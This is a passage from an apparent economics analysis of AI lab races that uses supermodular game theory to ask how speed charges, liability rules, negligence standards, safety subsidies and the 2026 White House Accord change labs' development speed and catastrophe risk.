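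This would not happen if the government charged each lab a percentage of its final payoff, at a rate that rose with its research share. Taking the logarithm of the payoff turns the charge into a separate term that depends only on the lab's own speed and the policy. The complementarity condition is therefore unchanged, and the charge pushes every lab towards slower research. So the theorem can apply to one charge and not to another that looks equally strict.

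Making labs share their findings has a larger effect. If every lab published its capability findings at once, all of them would work from the same frontier and only their average research share would matter. Gan shows that each lab would then want the average to be at the coordinated level. If one lab did more research, the others would want to do less to restore the average, so their speeds would be strategic substitutes. The labs would slow down a great deal, but not because of Theorem 6.

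### Using the theorem on part of the range

Complementarity doesn't have to hold at speeds that the labs would never choose. In the two-lab example, the cross-partial 6x_j(1 − x_j) is negative when the rival's speed is above 1, so A4 would fail if labs could choose speeds up to 1.5. But the benefit per unit of speed would still never exceed 1, while a lab's marginal cost would exceed 1 at any speed above 1. Speeds above 1 are therefore worse than speed 1 whatever the rival does. With those speeds removed, the theorem applies, and its conclusions cover every equilibrium of the larger game.

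Even if an analyst cannot rule out speeds outside a narrower range, the theorem still applies within that range if complementarity holds for every lab at every combination of speeds in it. The range must also include its endpoints, and each lab's best replies to speeds in the range must stay in the range, both before and after the policy. Otherwise, an apparent equilibrium at the edge may exist only because the analyst has prevented a lab from choosing a speed outside the range. Even when these conditions hold, the theorem covers only the equilibria within the range.

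In Gan's model with two labs and Π = 3B, the labs' speeds are complements when each lab has a better than one-in-three chance of winning. Both labs have that chance as long as they finish within about nine months of each other. If both keep their research shares between 6 and 21 per cent, each finishes in about 23 to 32 months, so their speeds are complements throughout this range. The range includes Gan's two-lab equilibrium, at 11 per cent.

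There is no such range for three labs with the same prize. Their chances of winning add up to one, so if those chances are unequal, at least one lab has a chance below one third and would slow down if a rival sped up.

### What is lost when one lab's best reply slopes down

Discouraged laggards also appear in an early AI race model by Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman, restated in *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (Bova, Müller and Harack, 2021). Each lab has a given capability and chooses a level of safety between 0 and 1. Its score is its capability minus its safety, the highest score wins, and the winner's safety is the probability of avoiding a disaster. If there is no disaster, a lab gets 1 for winning and 1 − e if a rival wins, where e measures how much the labs dislike losing to each other.

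Cutting safety encourages competitors to do the same, as Bova and colleagues write, but only up to a point. Suppose the leader's capability is 0.2 higher than the laggard's, e is 0.5, and the leader chooses a safety level of 0.4. To win, the laggard would have to choose a safety level below 0.2, which would make the win worth less than 0.2. Losing to the leader is worth half of 0.4, or 0.2, so the laggard gives up. A cut in safety that would have beaten a slower leader gains the laggard nothing against a faster one, which violates A4.

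A simple example shows how this can change the effect of policy. Suppose lab 1 is ahead and its best reply is 0.4 + 0.5x_2 − t, while lab 2 is behind and its best reply is 1.3 − 1.5x_1 − t, with speeds again limited to between 0 and 1. Lab 1 speeds up when lab 2 does, but lab 2 slows down when lab 1 speeds up.

| Who pays a charge of 0.07 | Lab 1's speed | Lab 2's speed | Combined speed |
|---|---|---|---|
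| Neither lab | 0.60 | 0.40 | 1.00 |
| Lab 1 only | 0.56 | 0.46 | 1.02 |
| Lab 2 only | 0.58 | 0.36 | 0.94 |
| Both labs | 0.54 | 0.42 | 0.96 |

When both labs pay, lab 2 speeds up, because it gains more from the leader's slowdown than it loses to the charge. When only the leader pays, the two labs together go faster than before. Each row shows the game's only equilibrium, since a rising best reply and a falling one can cross only once. A government would therefore know which equilibrium the labs will play, but could still be wrong about whether a policy will speed them up or slow them down.

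Reversing the order of one lab's choices works for two labs whose best replies both slope down, but it does not help here because it would make lab 1's best reply slope down and lab 2's slope up. With three labs whose choices are all substitutes, reversing one lab's order makes its choices complements to those of the other two, but those two labs' choices remain substitutes for each other.

Escobar (2024), in *Comparative statics in strategic form games*, points out that best replies in contests often rise and then fall. He proves that the direction of a policy's effect is still certain for some equilibrium if the policy's direct effect on each player's marginal return outweighs any opposing effect of rivals' reactions. In the example, lab 2's marginal return rises by 1.5 for each unit lab 1 slows, and lab 1 can slow by at most 0.6, so the charge must exceed 0.9 to meet this condition, which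 is very large. As the charge rises to 0.7, lab 1 slows to a stop and lab 2 speeds up from 0.4 to 0.6. Lab 2 returns to 0.4 only when the charge reaches 0.9.

A symmetric supermodular game always has an equilibrium in which every player makes the same choice, but without complementarity there may be none. When Gan halves the rate at which safety research produces knowledge, a numerical search finds no such equilibrium among the three labs.

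A government can sometimes predict a policy's effect without the theorem. If the labs in Gan's model are identical, the policy treats them equally, and delay reduces the hazard by more when research is faster, there is at most one interior equilibrium in which all the labs choose the same share. Anything that weakens the reward for finishing early lowers that share. But this argument does not cover equilibria in which the labs choose different shares, or policies that apply to only some labs.

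### Evidence about real labs

The main evidence that labs' speeds reinforce each other comes from what their leaders say. In January 2026, an interviewer asked Demis Hassabis, the chief executive of Google DeepMind, whether he would advocate a pause if he knew that every competitor would pause too. Fudenberg and Koh quote his answer, "I think so", and report that Amodei agreed. A leader might well say this if his lab would do best to go slowly when its rivals did. But he might also say it if his lab would gain from racing whatever the others did, and he wanted an agreement to prevent that. Askell and colleagues describe a race to the bottom of this second kind, in which every company would welcome a joint pause and still be tempted to break it.

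An experiment in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, 2026) offers some indirect support. Paired participants repeatedly chose between safe development, which moved them one step forward, and unsafe development, which moved them one and a half steps but added to their own risk of a setback. In the analysis of 2,888 decisions by 338 people, participants were more likely to choose unsafe development if their opponent had done so in the previous round. In one of the fuller statistical models, this nearly doubled the odds.

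The participants also tended to take more risks when they were behind and fewer when they were ahead, whereas Gan's model and that of Armstrong and his co-authors suggest that laggards would ease off, at least once they were far enough behind. The evidence for this second pattern is weaker, since the effect of race position depended on the participant's own last choice and was not significant in every statistical model. Both patterns come from exploratory analysis, which the researchers did after the data failed to support their preregistered hypotheses. People may also copy a risky opponent out of irritation or a sense of fairness, even if what they would gain from speed hasn't changed. In the experiment, a setback hurt only the player who had taken the risks, whereas a catastrophe in Gan's model destroys every lab's stake.

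Economists have methods for finding complementarities in market data. Vives and Vravosinos describe tests based on whether players' choices move together as complements or substitutes would, including tests that allow for several equilibria. The studies they list concern manufacturers' prices, investors withdrawing from mutual funds, and lenders in Argentina, where the expansion of a credit registry served as a natural experiment. For AI labs, the closest equivalent would be an event that slowed one lab for reasons unrelated to the others. Anthropic's six-week delay is hard to use this way because if other labs slow down in the same weeks, they may be responding to Anthropic's lower speed or to the same safety worries that led Anthropic to wait.

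## Liability for harm

When an AI system causes an accident, many of the people it hurts have no dealings with the company that built it. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) lists this among the reasons companies may invest too little in preventing harm. Liability law gives companies a reason to invest more by making them pay for the harm they cause. In October 2026, Representative Lori Trahan proposed a bill that would make it easier for third parties to sue AI developers (Wu, 2026, *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal*). Senators Josh Hawley and Chris Murphy introduced another bill, which would make developers and operators of AI agents liable for hacking incidents (Graham, 2026, *AI firms should be held liable for their models’ actions, lawmakers say*).

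Suppose a lab expects to pay L times the probability of an accident. By Theorem 6, increasing L cannot raise the highest or lowest equilibrium if two conditions hold. First, a higher L must not raise the marginal return to speed (A5 with τ = −L). Second, the labs' speeds must remain strategic complements once the payoff includes the expected payment (A4).

A5 fails if slower development is more dangerous. In Gan's model, delay gives safety researchers time to learn, but it also lengthens the period in which labs run dangerous systems. If the researchers learn nothing, delay only adds exposure, so slower development raises the risk at every research share. Liability would then encourage labs to speed up. The examples below assume that faster development is riskier.

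### Which accidents a lab pays for

The simplest rule makes each lab pay only for accidents it causes. If q(x_i) is the probability that lab i causes one, the lab expects to pay L·q(x_i), and its marginal return to speed falls by L·q′(x_i). The rival's speed does not affect this reduction, so the cross-partial is unchanged and the theorem applies.

If q(x) = 0.3x, a racing lab has a 30 per cent chance of causing an accident, and liability has the same effect as a speed charge of 0.3L. In the two-lab example, an L of 0.3 is equivalent to a charge of 0.09 and lowers the highest equilibrium from 1 to about 0.85.

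Gan makes a similar calculation for three labs, but to separate the causes of the race, not to propose a liability rule. Each lab normally bears only a third of the hazard its own research adds. If every lab had to count that hazard in full, each would cut its research share from 50 to 3.1 per cent of computing power, and the risk of catastrophe would fall from 75 to 33 per cent. Counting the full hazard does not change the condition for complementarity. Gan's three labs are on the boundary of that condition, so the game is not supermodular and Theorem 6 doesn't apply. The result compares two symmetric equilibria, and Gan's numerical checks do not prove that either is unique.

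Victims may be unable to tell whose system hurt them. A law might therefore make every lab pay L if any lab causes an accident. If the two labs' risks are independent, the probability of at least one accident is

q(x_i) + q(x_j) − q(x_i)q(x_j)

Liability reduces lab i's marginal return by L·q′(x_i)(1 − q(x_j)) and adds L·q′(x_i)·q′(x_j) to the cross-partial. This added term is never negative, so the theorem still applies and the complementarity is stronger. With q(x) = 0.3x, liability cuts the marginal return by 0.30L against a rival at speed 0 but by only 0.21L against a rival at speed 1. The cut is smaller because a faster rival is more likely to cause an accident, which makes a lab's own carelessness less likely to change what it pays.

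This rule therefore deters speed least when both labs are racing. An L of 0.3 lowers the highest equilibrium only to about 0.91, although each lab is now responsible for more accidents than under the simpler rule. The deterrent weakens because a lab pays the same sum however many accidents happen. If each lab paid L for every accident, its expected payment would be L(q(x_i) + q(x_j)), and the deterrent would again be 0.30L whatever its rival's speed.

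Risks may also compound, because two new systems released together might interact in untested ways or overwhelm the people who respond to accidents. Suppose the probability of an accident is 0.15(x_i + x_j)², which is 60 per cent when both labs race, and each lab pays L if one happens. The faster a lab's rival moves, the more an increase in the lab's own speed adds to the probability of an accident, and so to its expected liability. Liability therefore subtracts 0.3L from the cross-partial, which pushes the labs' speeds towards being strategic substitutes.

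| Liability rule | Cut in a racing lab's marginal return, rival at 0 | The same cut, rival at 1 | Added to the cross-partial | L above which only the slowest equilibrium is left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Own accidents only | 0.30L | 0.30L | 0 | 0.32 |
| Any accident, independent risks | 0.30L | 0.21L | 0.09L | 0.42 |
| Any accident, compounding risks | 0.30L | 0.60L | −0.30L | 0.21 |

With compounding risks, the full cross-partial in the example is 6x_j(1 − x_j) − 0.3L. For any positive L, this is negative when the rival's speed x_j is close to 0 or 1, which violates A4. Solving the example directly shows that, despite this violation, the highest equilibrium still falls as L rises, and faster than under the other rules.

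It can matter when labs' speeds are only weak complements to begin with. Take the earlier pair of labs that care only about their lead, and let the gain of 0.8 from an extra unit of speed shrink by 0.5 for each unit of lead. Lab 2 is already liable for compounding risks with an L of 3, and the government now extends the same liability to lab 1. Lab 1 slows from 0.61 to 0.29, but lab 2 speeds up from 0.23 to 0.29, because its speed is less dangerous when its rival is slower. Their combined speed still falls. But the theorem would have ruled out lab 2 speeding up, and a government worried mainly about lab 2 would have made its problem worse.

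### Caps, bankruptcy and insurance

A company cannot pay more than it has, so in the example where each lab is liable for its own accidents, a lab with assets of 0.2 expects to lose at most 0.2 after an accident, whatever damages the court awards. Two such labs can still race at 0.92, and raising L above 0.2 has no effect. The theorem still holds because neither equilibrium rises, but liability can end the race only if the labs can pay more than 0.32.

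If competition also makes labs poorer, a lab has less to lose when its rival is fast. Its expected payment is then q(x_i)W(x_j), where W is the amount the lab could pay, which falls as the rival speeds up. This adds a positive term, −q′(x_i)W′(x_j), to the cross-partial. Limited assets therefore make the labs' speeds reinforce each other more strongly, and they weaken liability most when the race is fastest.

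Compulsory insurance can make more money available to pay damages. *Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses* (2024) proposes that liability for critical AI accidents be strict, exclusive and capped, as it is in the nuclear power industry. Strict means that victims need not prove the developer was at fault, and exclusive means that nobody else can be sued. The paper supports a cap by arguing that insurers can cover a limited loss, and that a higher limit would probably have little effect on safety spending for very rare disasters.

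Insurance slows a lab only if the premium rises with the lab's speed, so an insurer would have to observe that speed and price the risk accordingly. A flat premium, like a flat licence fee, would not slow the lab.

Evidence from other industries only modestly supports the idea that liability makes competing firms safer. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) reviews studies in which more liability sometimes had little or no effect on product safety, and its effect on innovation reversed as liability increased.

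### Negligence standards

Under a negligence rule, a company pays only if it failed to take reasonable care. According to Reuters' *US Senators Mull Pact Requiring AI Giants to Prevent Catastrophic Risks* (2026), senators were debating such a "duty of care" in September 2026, under which the commerce secretary could ask developers to prove they were taking reasonable steps.

In the two-lab example, a court might treat any speed above a standard s as negligent. A lab then pays for its own accidents only if its speed exceeds s. Raising damages L while holding s fixed passes both checks. The payment depends only on the lab's own speed, so A4 is unaffected, and higher damages never make speeding up more attractive.

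A negligence rule can also lower the highest equilibrium more than strict liability does with the same damages. With q(x) = 0.3x and L = 0.2, the highest equilibrium is 0.92 under strict liability. A negligence standard of 0.8 lowers it to 0.8, because a lab that keeps to the standard owes no damages.

Tightening the standard is less safe. If the court lowers it from 0.8 to 0.5, the highest equilibrium rises from 0.8 back to 0.92. Leaving aside the harm from its rival, a lab facing a rival at 0.92 earns 0.43 after damages if it also goes at 0.92. Slowing to 0.8 would have earned it 0.47 under the old standard, but slowing to 0.5 earns only 0.37, so both labs stop complying. This violates A5 because a lab at 0.8 used to pay no damages and would have become liable by speeding up, whereas under the new standard it is already liable and speeding up adds less to its damages.

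Courts often judge reasonable care partly by what others in the industry do. If going no faster than a rival counted as reasonable care, neither of two racing labs would be negligent, and racing would remain an equilibrium however large the damages were.

*A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) objects that judges and juries without expertise would write the first substantive standards for AI, and that delay is risky when the United States is competing with China. The theorem doesn't require a clear standard, because higher damages lower the marginal return to speed as long as labs expect that going faster makes a court more likely to find them negligent. But the objection is also about whether courts would reward the right precautions, which the theorem doesn't address because it only covers speed.

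### When only the winner pays

A lab that loses the race may never release a product, so it may never owe damages. If the labs are level, this strengthens the complementarity between their speeds, because a faster rival makes a lab less likely to win and therefore less likely to pay damages for rushing. For a lab that is far ahead, the effect may be the opposite.

*Innovation, Tort Law, and Competition* (Baumann and Heine, 2013) models a race of this kind among any number of firms. Each firm chooses a rate of innovation, which is its chance of success in each short period, and pays a running cost until one firm succeeds. The winner gets a monopoly, but a product developed faster is more likely to harm its buyers. If it does, a court makes the winner pay the harm multiplied by a damages factor.

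Baumann and Heine find that the firms' rates are strategic complements as long as expected profits are positive. Taking the logarithm of expected profit also shows this. Rivals' rates enter a firm's expected profit only through a divisor, the interest rate plus the sum of all firms' rates, and the logarithm turns that divisor into a separate term with a positive cross-partial. At any given product price, the game is therefore log-supermodular wherever profits are positive, and higher damages lower the marginal return to speed.

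However, buyers pay more for a product if they expect better compensation, and the higher price offsets part of the deterrent. Baumann and Heine therefore solve for a symmetric equilibrium in which buyers correctly predict how fast the firms will go, and find that higher damages slow the firms down. They do not show that this equilibrium is the only one, but they assume it is stable, which rules out one that moves the wrong way, like the middle equilibrium in the two-lab example.

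They also work out how large damages should be. A single firm with no competitors should pay exactly the harm it causes. With competitors, each firm should pay a multiple of the harm that is greater than one and rises with the number of firms, because each ignores the profits the others lose when it speeds up. The calculation leaves out the benefits an innovation may bring other researchers, which would be a reason for lower damages.

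### Liability in a race to deploy first

Tan (2026), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, considers two players who could each deploy artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system that can do all human cognitive work. Whoever deploys first pays a cost I. With probability π the system is safe and the leader gains its value V, while the follower gets nothing. Otherwise there is a catastrophe that costs each of them D. The payoffs are

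Leader: πV − (1 − π)D − I

Follower: −(1 − π)D

Tan assumes that a player deploys once leading pays more than following. A catastrophe costs both players the same, so it doesn't affect the comparison, and the leader deploys as soon as V exceeds I/π. If π is 0.8, I is 10 and D is 100, the leader deploys once V exceeds 12.5 but loses money on average until V reaches 37.5. Tan calls the range between these two values the "suicide region".

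A private liability that only the leader pays does not cancel. If the leader owes an extra K after a catastrophe, the threshold for deployment becomes

(I + (1 − π)K)/π

Tan shows that a liability K of 2D raises the threshold to the level at which deployment is worthwhile for the two players together. In the example, the liability is 200 and the threshold is 62.5. A liability of D, or 100, raises the threshold to 37.5, which is enough to eliminate the suicide region as first defined. A liability of 2D also makes the leader take into account the damage to its rival.

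Even with the larger sum, a leader can deploy when it expects to lose by doing so. At a value of 62.5, it expects to gain 50 and to lose 10 in costs, 20 in direct damage and 40 in liability, for a net loss of 20. It deploys because it would also lose 20 if it let its rival go first.

The result depends on a single threshold, and Tan does not discuss supermodularity or multiple equilibria. The payoffs cover only cases in which somebody deploys, so checking A4 requires adding the others. Suppose both players get 0 if both wait, and each is equally likely to come first if both try to deploy. At a value of 30, a player whose rival waits gets −6 by deploying and 0 by waiting, while a player whose rival deploys gets −13 by deploying and −20 by waiting, so both waiting and both deploying are equilibria. This version is supermodular whenever the players' combined payoff from deployment is negative,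 because a rival's decision to deploy then makes deploying more attractive.

With a liability of 100 and a value of 30, waiting becomes the better choice whatever the rival does. Liability therefore lowers the highest equilibrium from both deploying to both waiting, as Theorem 6 implies. The race also looks less inevitable in the extended game than Tan suggests, because even without liability, two players who trusted each other to wait would both wait.

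Tan also considers sharing the prize. In the same example, guaranteeing the follower 40 per cent of the system's value would raise the threshold to 62.5 without any liability.

### Liability in the AI supply chain

Companies often build products on a model rented from a developer, so a law must also decide which of the two should pay for harm. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) studies one model provider that serves several competing firms. The provider and the firms invest in safety, and the firms negotiate the fees they pay for the model and then choose how much to sell. Only the firms pay for accidents in the main version, but an extension makes the provider liable as well.

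If the law only moves part of the firms' existing liability to the provider, safety investment and profits stay the same. The provider raises its fees to cover its new liability, and the firms can afford the higher fees because their own liability has fallen by the same amount.

New liability has two opposing effects on investment in safety. It makes accidents that safety work can prevent more expensive, which encourages investment. But the provider must also pay for accidents that safety work cannot prevent, which makes the whole business less profitable and safety work less worthwhile. In Tsoy's formulas, when liability for unpreventable accidents takes away a tenth of the margin between what the first buyers will pay and what production costs, investment rises only if liability makes preventable accidents at least 11 per cent more expensive.

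The game is not supermodular. The firms' output choices are strategic substitutes, and their safety investments do not affect each other in Tsoy's approximation. The conclusions come from a formula with one solution, so equilibrium selection does not arise. Tsoy excludes catastrophic risks, and nobody in the model chooses a development speed. In a race, lower profits might well help, because a smaller prize gives labs less reason to hurry, though also less reason to spend on safety.

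### Collecting after a catastrophe

Liability may not deter the worst accidents, because nobody may be left to sue or to pay. A lab that understood this would ignore any payment due only after such an accident. If courts could collect after only half of all accidents, the expected payment would halve, and the L needed to leave only the slowest equilibrium in the example with own accidents would double from 0.32 to 0.64. If courts could never collect, no L would be large enough.

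Tan's reply is to collect the money beforehand. A developer would put capital into escrow or a catastrophe bond before deployment, and would forfeit it for deploying a system without independent safety certification, whether or not a catastrophe followed. This removes the need for a working court afterwards. Under Tan's formula, the leader pays only if the system turns out to be unsafe, which has a probability of 20 per cent in the example above. If the leader were instead certain to forfeit its deposit for deploying without a certificate, it would need to post only 40, not 200, to have the same incentive to wait.

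For a global disaster, even the smaller deposit could exceed what any company or country owns, and Tan concedes that posting 2D would be impossible. The argument for a partial deposit is that it still raises the threshold, and that developers cannot tell in advance whether a failure would be survivable. If the same flaws cause both survivable and fatal accidents, making developers pay for the survivable ones also discourages the fatal ones. That is plausible for a lab that skips tests to save time, but less so if the worst failures come from dangers that smaller accidents would never reveal.

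A deposit for deployment also does not apply to the earlier stages of the race. A lab could still train its models as fast as possible and slow down only to obtain the certificate. The deposit would lower the marginal return to development speed only if labs that worked faster had to post a larger deposit or were more likely to lose it.

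## Safety subsidies and safety requirements

A speed charge acts directly on the choice that a government wants to change. A safety subsidy pays labs for something else, such as testing or alignment research, and affects speed only through the link between the two. If safety effort makes speed less rewarding, the subsidy slows labs down. If safety effort makes speed less dangerous, and so more attractive, the same subsidy speeds them up. (Payments for reporting hazards are a different matter, because they also change what rivals know.)

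### When speed and safety compete

Suppose lab i chooses speed x_i and safety effort s_i, and the government pays b for each unit of safety effort. The subsidy raises the marginal return to safety effort by b and leaves the marginal return to speed unchanged. To use Theorem 6, we need an order in which each lab's two choices reinforce each other. If speed and safety compete, we should rank plans with more speed and less safety effort as higher. The highest equilibrium then has the fastest speeds and the least safety effort, and the subsidy pushes every lab towards lower plans.

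With smooth payoffs, the game is supermodular in this order if five second derivatives have the right signs. The speed charge required only the second of these conditions.

| Condition | In words | How it could fail |
|---|---|---|
| ∂²u_i/∂x_i∂s_i ≤ 0 | A lab's own safety effort does not raise its marginal return to speed | Safety work makes accidents at high speed less likely |
| ∂²u_i/∂x_i∂x_j ≥ 0 | A faster rival does not lower a lab's marginal return to speed | A lab far behind gives up |
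| ∂²u_i/∂x_i∂s_j ≤ 0 | A safer rival does not raise a lab's marginal return to speed | A safer rival makes a shared catastrophe less likely, so the prize is worth more |
| ∂²u_i/∂s_i∂x_j ≤ 0 | A faster rival does not raise a lab's marginal return to safety effort | Risks compound, so a fast rival makes a lab's own carelessness more costly |
| ∂²u_i/∂s_i∂s_j ≥ 0 | A safer rival does not lower a lab's marginal return to safety effort | A lab uses its rival's safety research instead of doing its own |

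If all five hold, a higher subsidy cannot raise any lab's speed or reduce its safety effort in either extremal equilibrium.

The two-lab example needs only a few extra terms to show this. Let each unit of safety effort bring a lab a private benefit of 0.5, let effort cost s_i²/2, and let speed and effort get in each other's way at a cost of 0.5x_i s_i. With effort between 0 and 1 and no speed charge, lab i earns

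x_i(3x_j² − 2x_j³) − x_i²/2 − 1.5x_j + (0.5 + b)s_i − s_i²/2 − 0.5x_i s_i

The lab's own cross-partial is −0.5, and the three cross-lab derivatives that involve safety are zero, so all five conditions hold. A lab's best safety effort is 0.5 + b − 0.5x_i, where b is the subsidy and x_i is the lab's speed. Without a subsidy, racing labs make no safety effort. A subsidy of 0.08 lowers their speed from 1 to 0.93 and raises their effort to 0.12. Effort rises by more than 0.08 because safety work is easier for slower labs. Once the subsidy exceeds about 0.104, racing is no longer an equilibrium.

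This order also solves the earlier problem of a lab that divides a fixed stock of chips between two projects. The lab's options do not form a lattice when more of each project counts as higher. But if one project is speed and the other is safety, and less safety counts as higher, then the least upper bound of "all speed" and "all safety" is "all speed", and the greatest lower bound is "all safety". The lab has enough chips for either plan.

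In the race model that Bova and colleagues restate, a lab's score is its capability c minus its safety s, so each unit of safety lowers the score by one unit. If the score stands for speed x, then s = c − x, and a subsidy of b per unit of safety pays the lab bc − bx. This is a fixed sum minus a charge of b per unit of speed, so under this one-for-one trade-off, subsidising safety gives labs the same incentives as charging for speed.

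### When safety makes speed more attractive

Liability for accidents can change the direction in which a safety subsidy pushes speed. Suppose a lab causes an accident with probability 0.5x(1 − s) and pays damages L. Extra speed then raises expected damages less for a careful lab, so liability adds 0.5L to the cross-partial between the lab's own speed and safety. In the example above, the cross-partial becomes −0.5 + 0.5L, which is positive when L exceeds 1.

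A simple version of this case drops the private benefit of safety and changes the last term of the payoff from −0.5x_i s_i to +0.5x_i s_i. The game is then supermodular if more speed and more safety both count as higher. Theorem 6 implies that a subsidy cannot reduce speed or safety in the highest or lowest equilibrium.

| Subsidy | Competing: lowest equilibrium | Competing: highest equilibrium | Supporting: lowest equilibrium | Supporting: highest equilibrium |
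|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | speed 0, effort 0.50 | speed 1, effort 0 | speed 0, effort 0 | speed 1, effort 0.50 |
| 0.08 | speed 0, effort 0.58 | speed 0.93, effort 0.12 | speed 0.07, effort 0.12 | speed 1, effort 0.58 |
| 0.11 | speed 0, effort 0.61 | the same | speed 1, effort 0.61 | the same |

At a subsidy of 0.11, each version has a single equilibrium. Labs end up pacing if speed and safety compete and racing if the two support each other, although the government subsidizes the same thing in both versions.

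The theorem does not determine whether total risk rises or falls in the second version, because speed raises it and safety effort lowers it. With the accident probability of 0.5x(1 − s), a subsidy of 0.08 lowers each racing lab's risk from 25 to 21 per cent but raises each pacing lab's risk from zero to about 3 per cent. A subsidy of 0.11 would end the pacing equilibrium, and the risk for labs that had been pacing would rise from zero to about 20 per cent.

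Labs with a fixed stock of computing power can add safety work without slowing down only if they cut something else. Gan (2026), in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, considers taking the computing power from customers. The model has a single lab that starts with 50 per cent of its computing power in capability research, 5 per cent in safety research and 45 per cent serving customers. If customers give up 11.5 per cent of the services they would otherwise receive during the period, and the lab does most of the extra safety work early, the risk of catastrophe falls from 75 to 51 per cent and every capability still arrives on the same date.

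Customers sometimes lose less if the computing power is taken from capability research instead. Gan finds that this depends mainly on how much of the computing power freed at the end of the race could be used to serve them. Speed and safety may therefore conflict in some labs but not others.

### Minimum standards and fines

A government could require a minimum level of safety effort instead of paying for it. If labs pay a fine for each unit by which they fall short, raising the minimum increases the marginal return to effort for labs whose effort is between the old minimum and the new one, without lowering it for any other lab. The requirement therefore satisfies A5, as a subsidy does. In the version where speed and safety compete, a requirement of 0.12 that every lab obeys slows racing labs to 0.93, the same as a subsidy of 0.08, and costs the government nothing.

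A single fixed fine for any breach is riskier for the same reason a negligence standard is. If the government requires more than labs are willing to do, they may stop complying and cut the safety effort they were already making.

Researchers disagree more about the side effects of such measures than about whether they work. In *Mediating Artificial Intelligence Developments through Negative and Positive Incentives*, Han, Pereira, Lenaerts and colleagues (2020) compare punishing unsafe developers with rewarding safe ones in an idealised race. Punishment improves behaviour over a wider range of costs, but it can suppress useful innovation when the risk is low.

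Tsoy reaches a similar conclusion for companies that build products on a rented model. Fines and audits cost the government little but reduce profits, and very strict standards could drive the model's provider out of the market. Subsidies raise profits but require public money, and they have to go to the right company. The companies cut back their own safety training when the provider does more, so once the provider does enough for all of them, only a subsidy to the provider increases total safety training.

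### How labs respond to a higher safety share

Gan's model of three racing labs gives a sense of how much the labs' speed could respond. Gan raises every lab's safety share above the baseline of 5 per cent of computing power and lets the labs choose how much to spend on capability research. The last column, derived from the model's formulas, shows what the risk would have been if the labs had not changed their speed.

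| Safety share | Capability research share | Risk of catastrophe | Risk if research had stayed at 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 50% | 75% | 75% |
| 10% | 58.9% | 67.5% | 65% |
| 25% | 75% | 53.6% | 46% |

At a safety share of 25 per cent, the labs spend all of their remaining computing power on capability research and leave none for customers. The requirement makes everyone safer, but faster racing offsets about a quarter of the potential safety gain.

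In the baseline equilibrium, a lab that delays by one more month loses about 2.75 per cent of its expected payoff, mostly because it is less likely to win the prize. Delay also gives safety researchers more time, which lowers the risk of catastrophe for everyone. The lab slows down until its own share of that benefit just offsets the loss.

Raising the safety share from 5 to 25 per cent makes safety knowledge grow about 1.6 times as fast. With more knowledge, less danger is left for further delay to remove. The labs therefore gain less from delay while losing as much as before, so they speed up.

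A policy might instead make safety research more productive, for example by giving researchers better tools. If each month of research produced 25 per cent more knowledge, the risk would fall from 75 to 63 per cent with no change in speed. But the labs respond by raising their research share to 61 per cent, so the risk falls only to 66 per cent. Across the improvements Gan tests, up to a doubling of productivity, faster racing cancels 26–34 per cent of the reduction in risk.

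More safety work can also slow the race. When safety research is only three quarters as productive as in the baseline, delay removes so little danger that labs race at 95 per cent, with an 89 per cent risk. Raising the safety share from 5 to about 14 per cent would restore the baseline rate of learning. The labs would then slow to 50 per cent, and the risk would fall to 75 per cent. Beyond that rate of learning, more safety work speeds the race up, so the cross-partial between a lab's own speed and safety changes sign, and neither way of ordering the choices works throughout. A government that does not know how productive safety research is cannot tell whether a requirement will speed labs up or slow them down.

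These figures, like the baseline risk of 75 per cent, are illustrations. Each comes from one symmetric equilibrium that Gan selected, and other equilibria may exist. The figures also describe a requirement rather than a subsidy, because Gan fixes the safety share instead of letting labs choose it. Gan does this because customers contribute nothing to the labs' payoffs in the model, so a lab free to choose would move all of its customers' computing power into safety.

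### The White House Accord

On 29 September 2026, President Trump signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, his new term for AI, together with leaders of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and the chipmaker Nvidia. As Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, reports, it calls for four layers of oversight:

- internal controls that monitor what models can do and whether they behave as intended
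- an internal team that checks those controls
- an independent external auditor or evaluator
- an independent committee of the board, which receives the reports and ensures that the company fixes problems

The accord is voluntary and creates no new regulatory requirements, though Trump called it morally binding. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summarizes its terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." Wheeler (2026), in *Trump’s ‘morally binding’ AI pact is not enough*, objects that the accord lets companies define the scope of their own oversight.

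Gan applies the model to the accord and concludes that it will not slow the race, because it neither limits speed nor reduces what each lab gains from finishing early. The accord could lower the risk by increasing safety effort. But even if it led every lab to spend 25 per cent of its computing power on safety, a very large change, the risk would still be 53.6 per cent. A common rule that also limited speed would reduce the risk to 4.1 per cent. Writing the four layers into law would make them binding but would still leave each lab free to choose its speed.

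This is a reasonable reading of an agreement that does not mention speed, but the numbers make it look more certain than it is. If safety research is less productive than in Gan's baseline, extra safety effort would slow the labs too. The model also leaves out audits. A board might delay an AI model after an auditor found a serious problem, and the accord's effect on speed would then depend on how often that happened.

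### Why slower development can be more dangerous

So far, lower speed has mostly meant lower risk, except that delay can add exposure in Gan's model. The danger there has two sources. Step hazard comes from each advance in capability, because nobody yet knows how the stronger system will behave. State hazard comes from each month that a system of a given capability is in use. Safety knowledge reduces both. Adding up the danger over the whole path gives

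H = ∫ [h(F)/f(F) + k(F)] e^(−σt(F)) dF

Here F is capability, which runs from 0 to 1, and h and k are the state and step hazards before safety knowledge reduces them. The lab progresses at pace f and reaches capability F at date t, and safety knowledge grows at rate σ.

Slowing down makes f smaller, so the lab spends longer at each level and accumulates more state hazard. It also makes every date t later, which gives safety knowledge more time to grow and shrinks the whole expression. In the baseline, one more month of delay lowers H by 0.108 through extra knowledge and raises it by 0.026 through longer exposure, so delay helps. If the race took 9 months at full speed instead of 18, with the same overall risk, the two effects would be 0.110 and 0.064, and delay would help much less.

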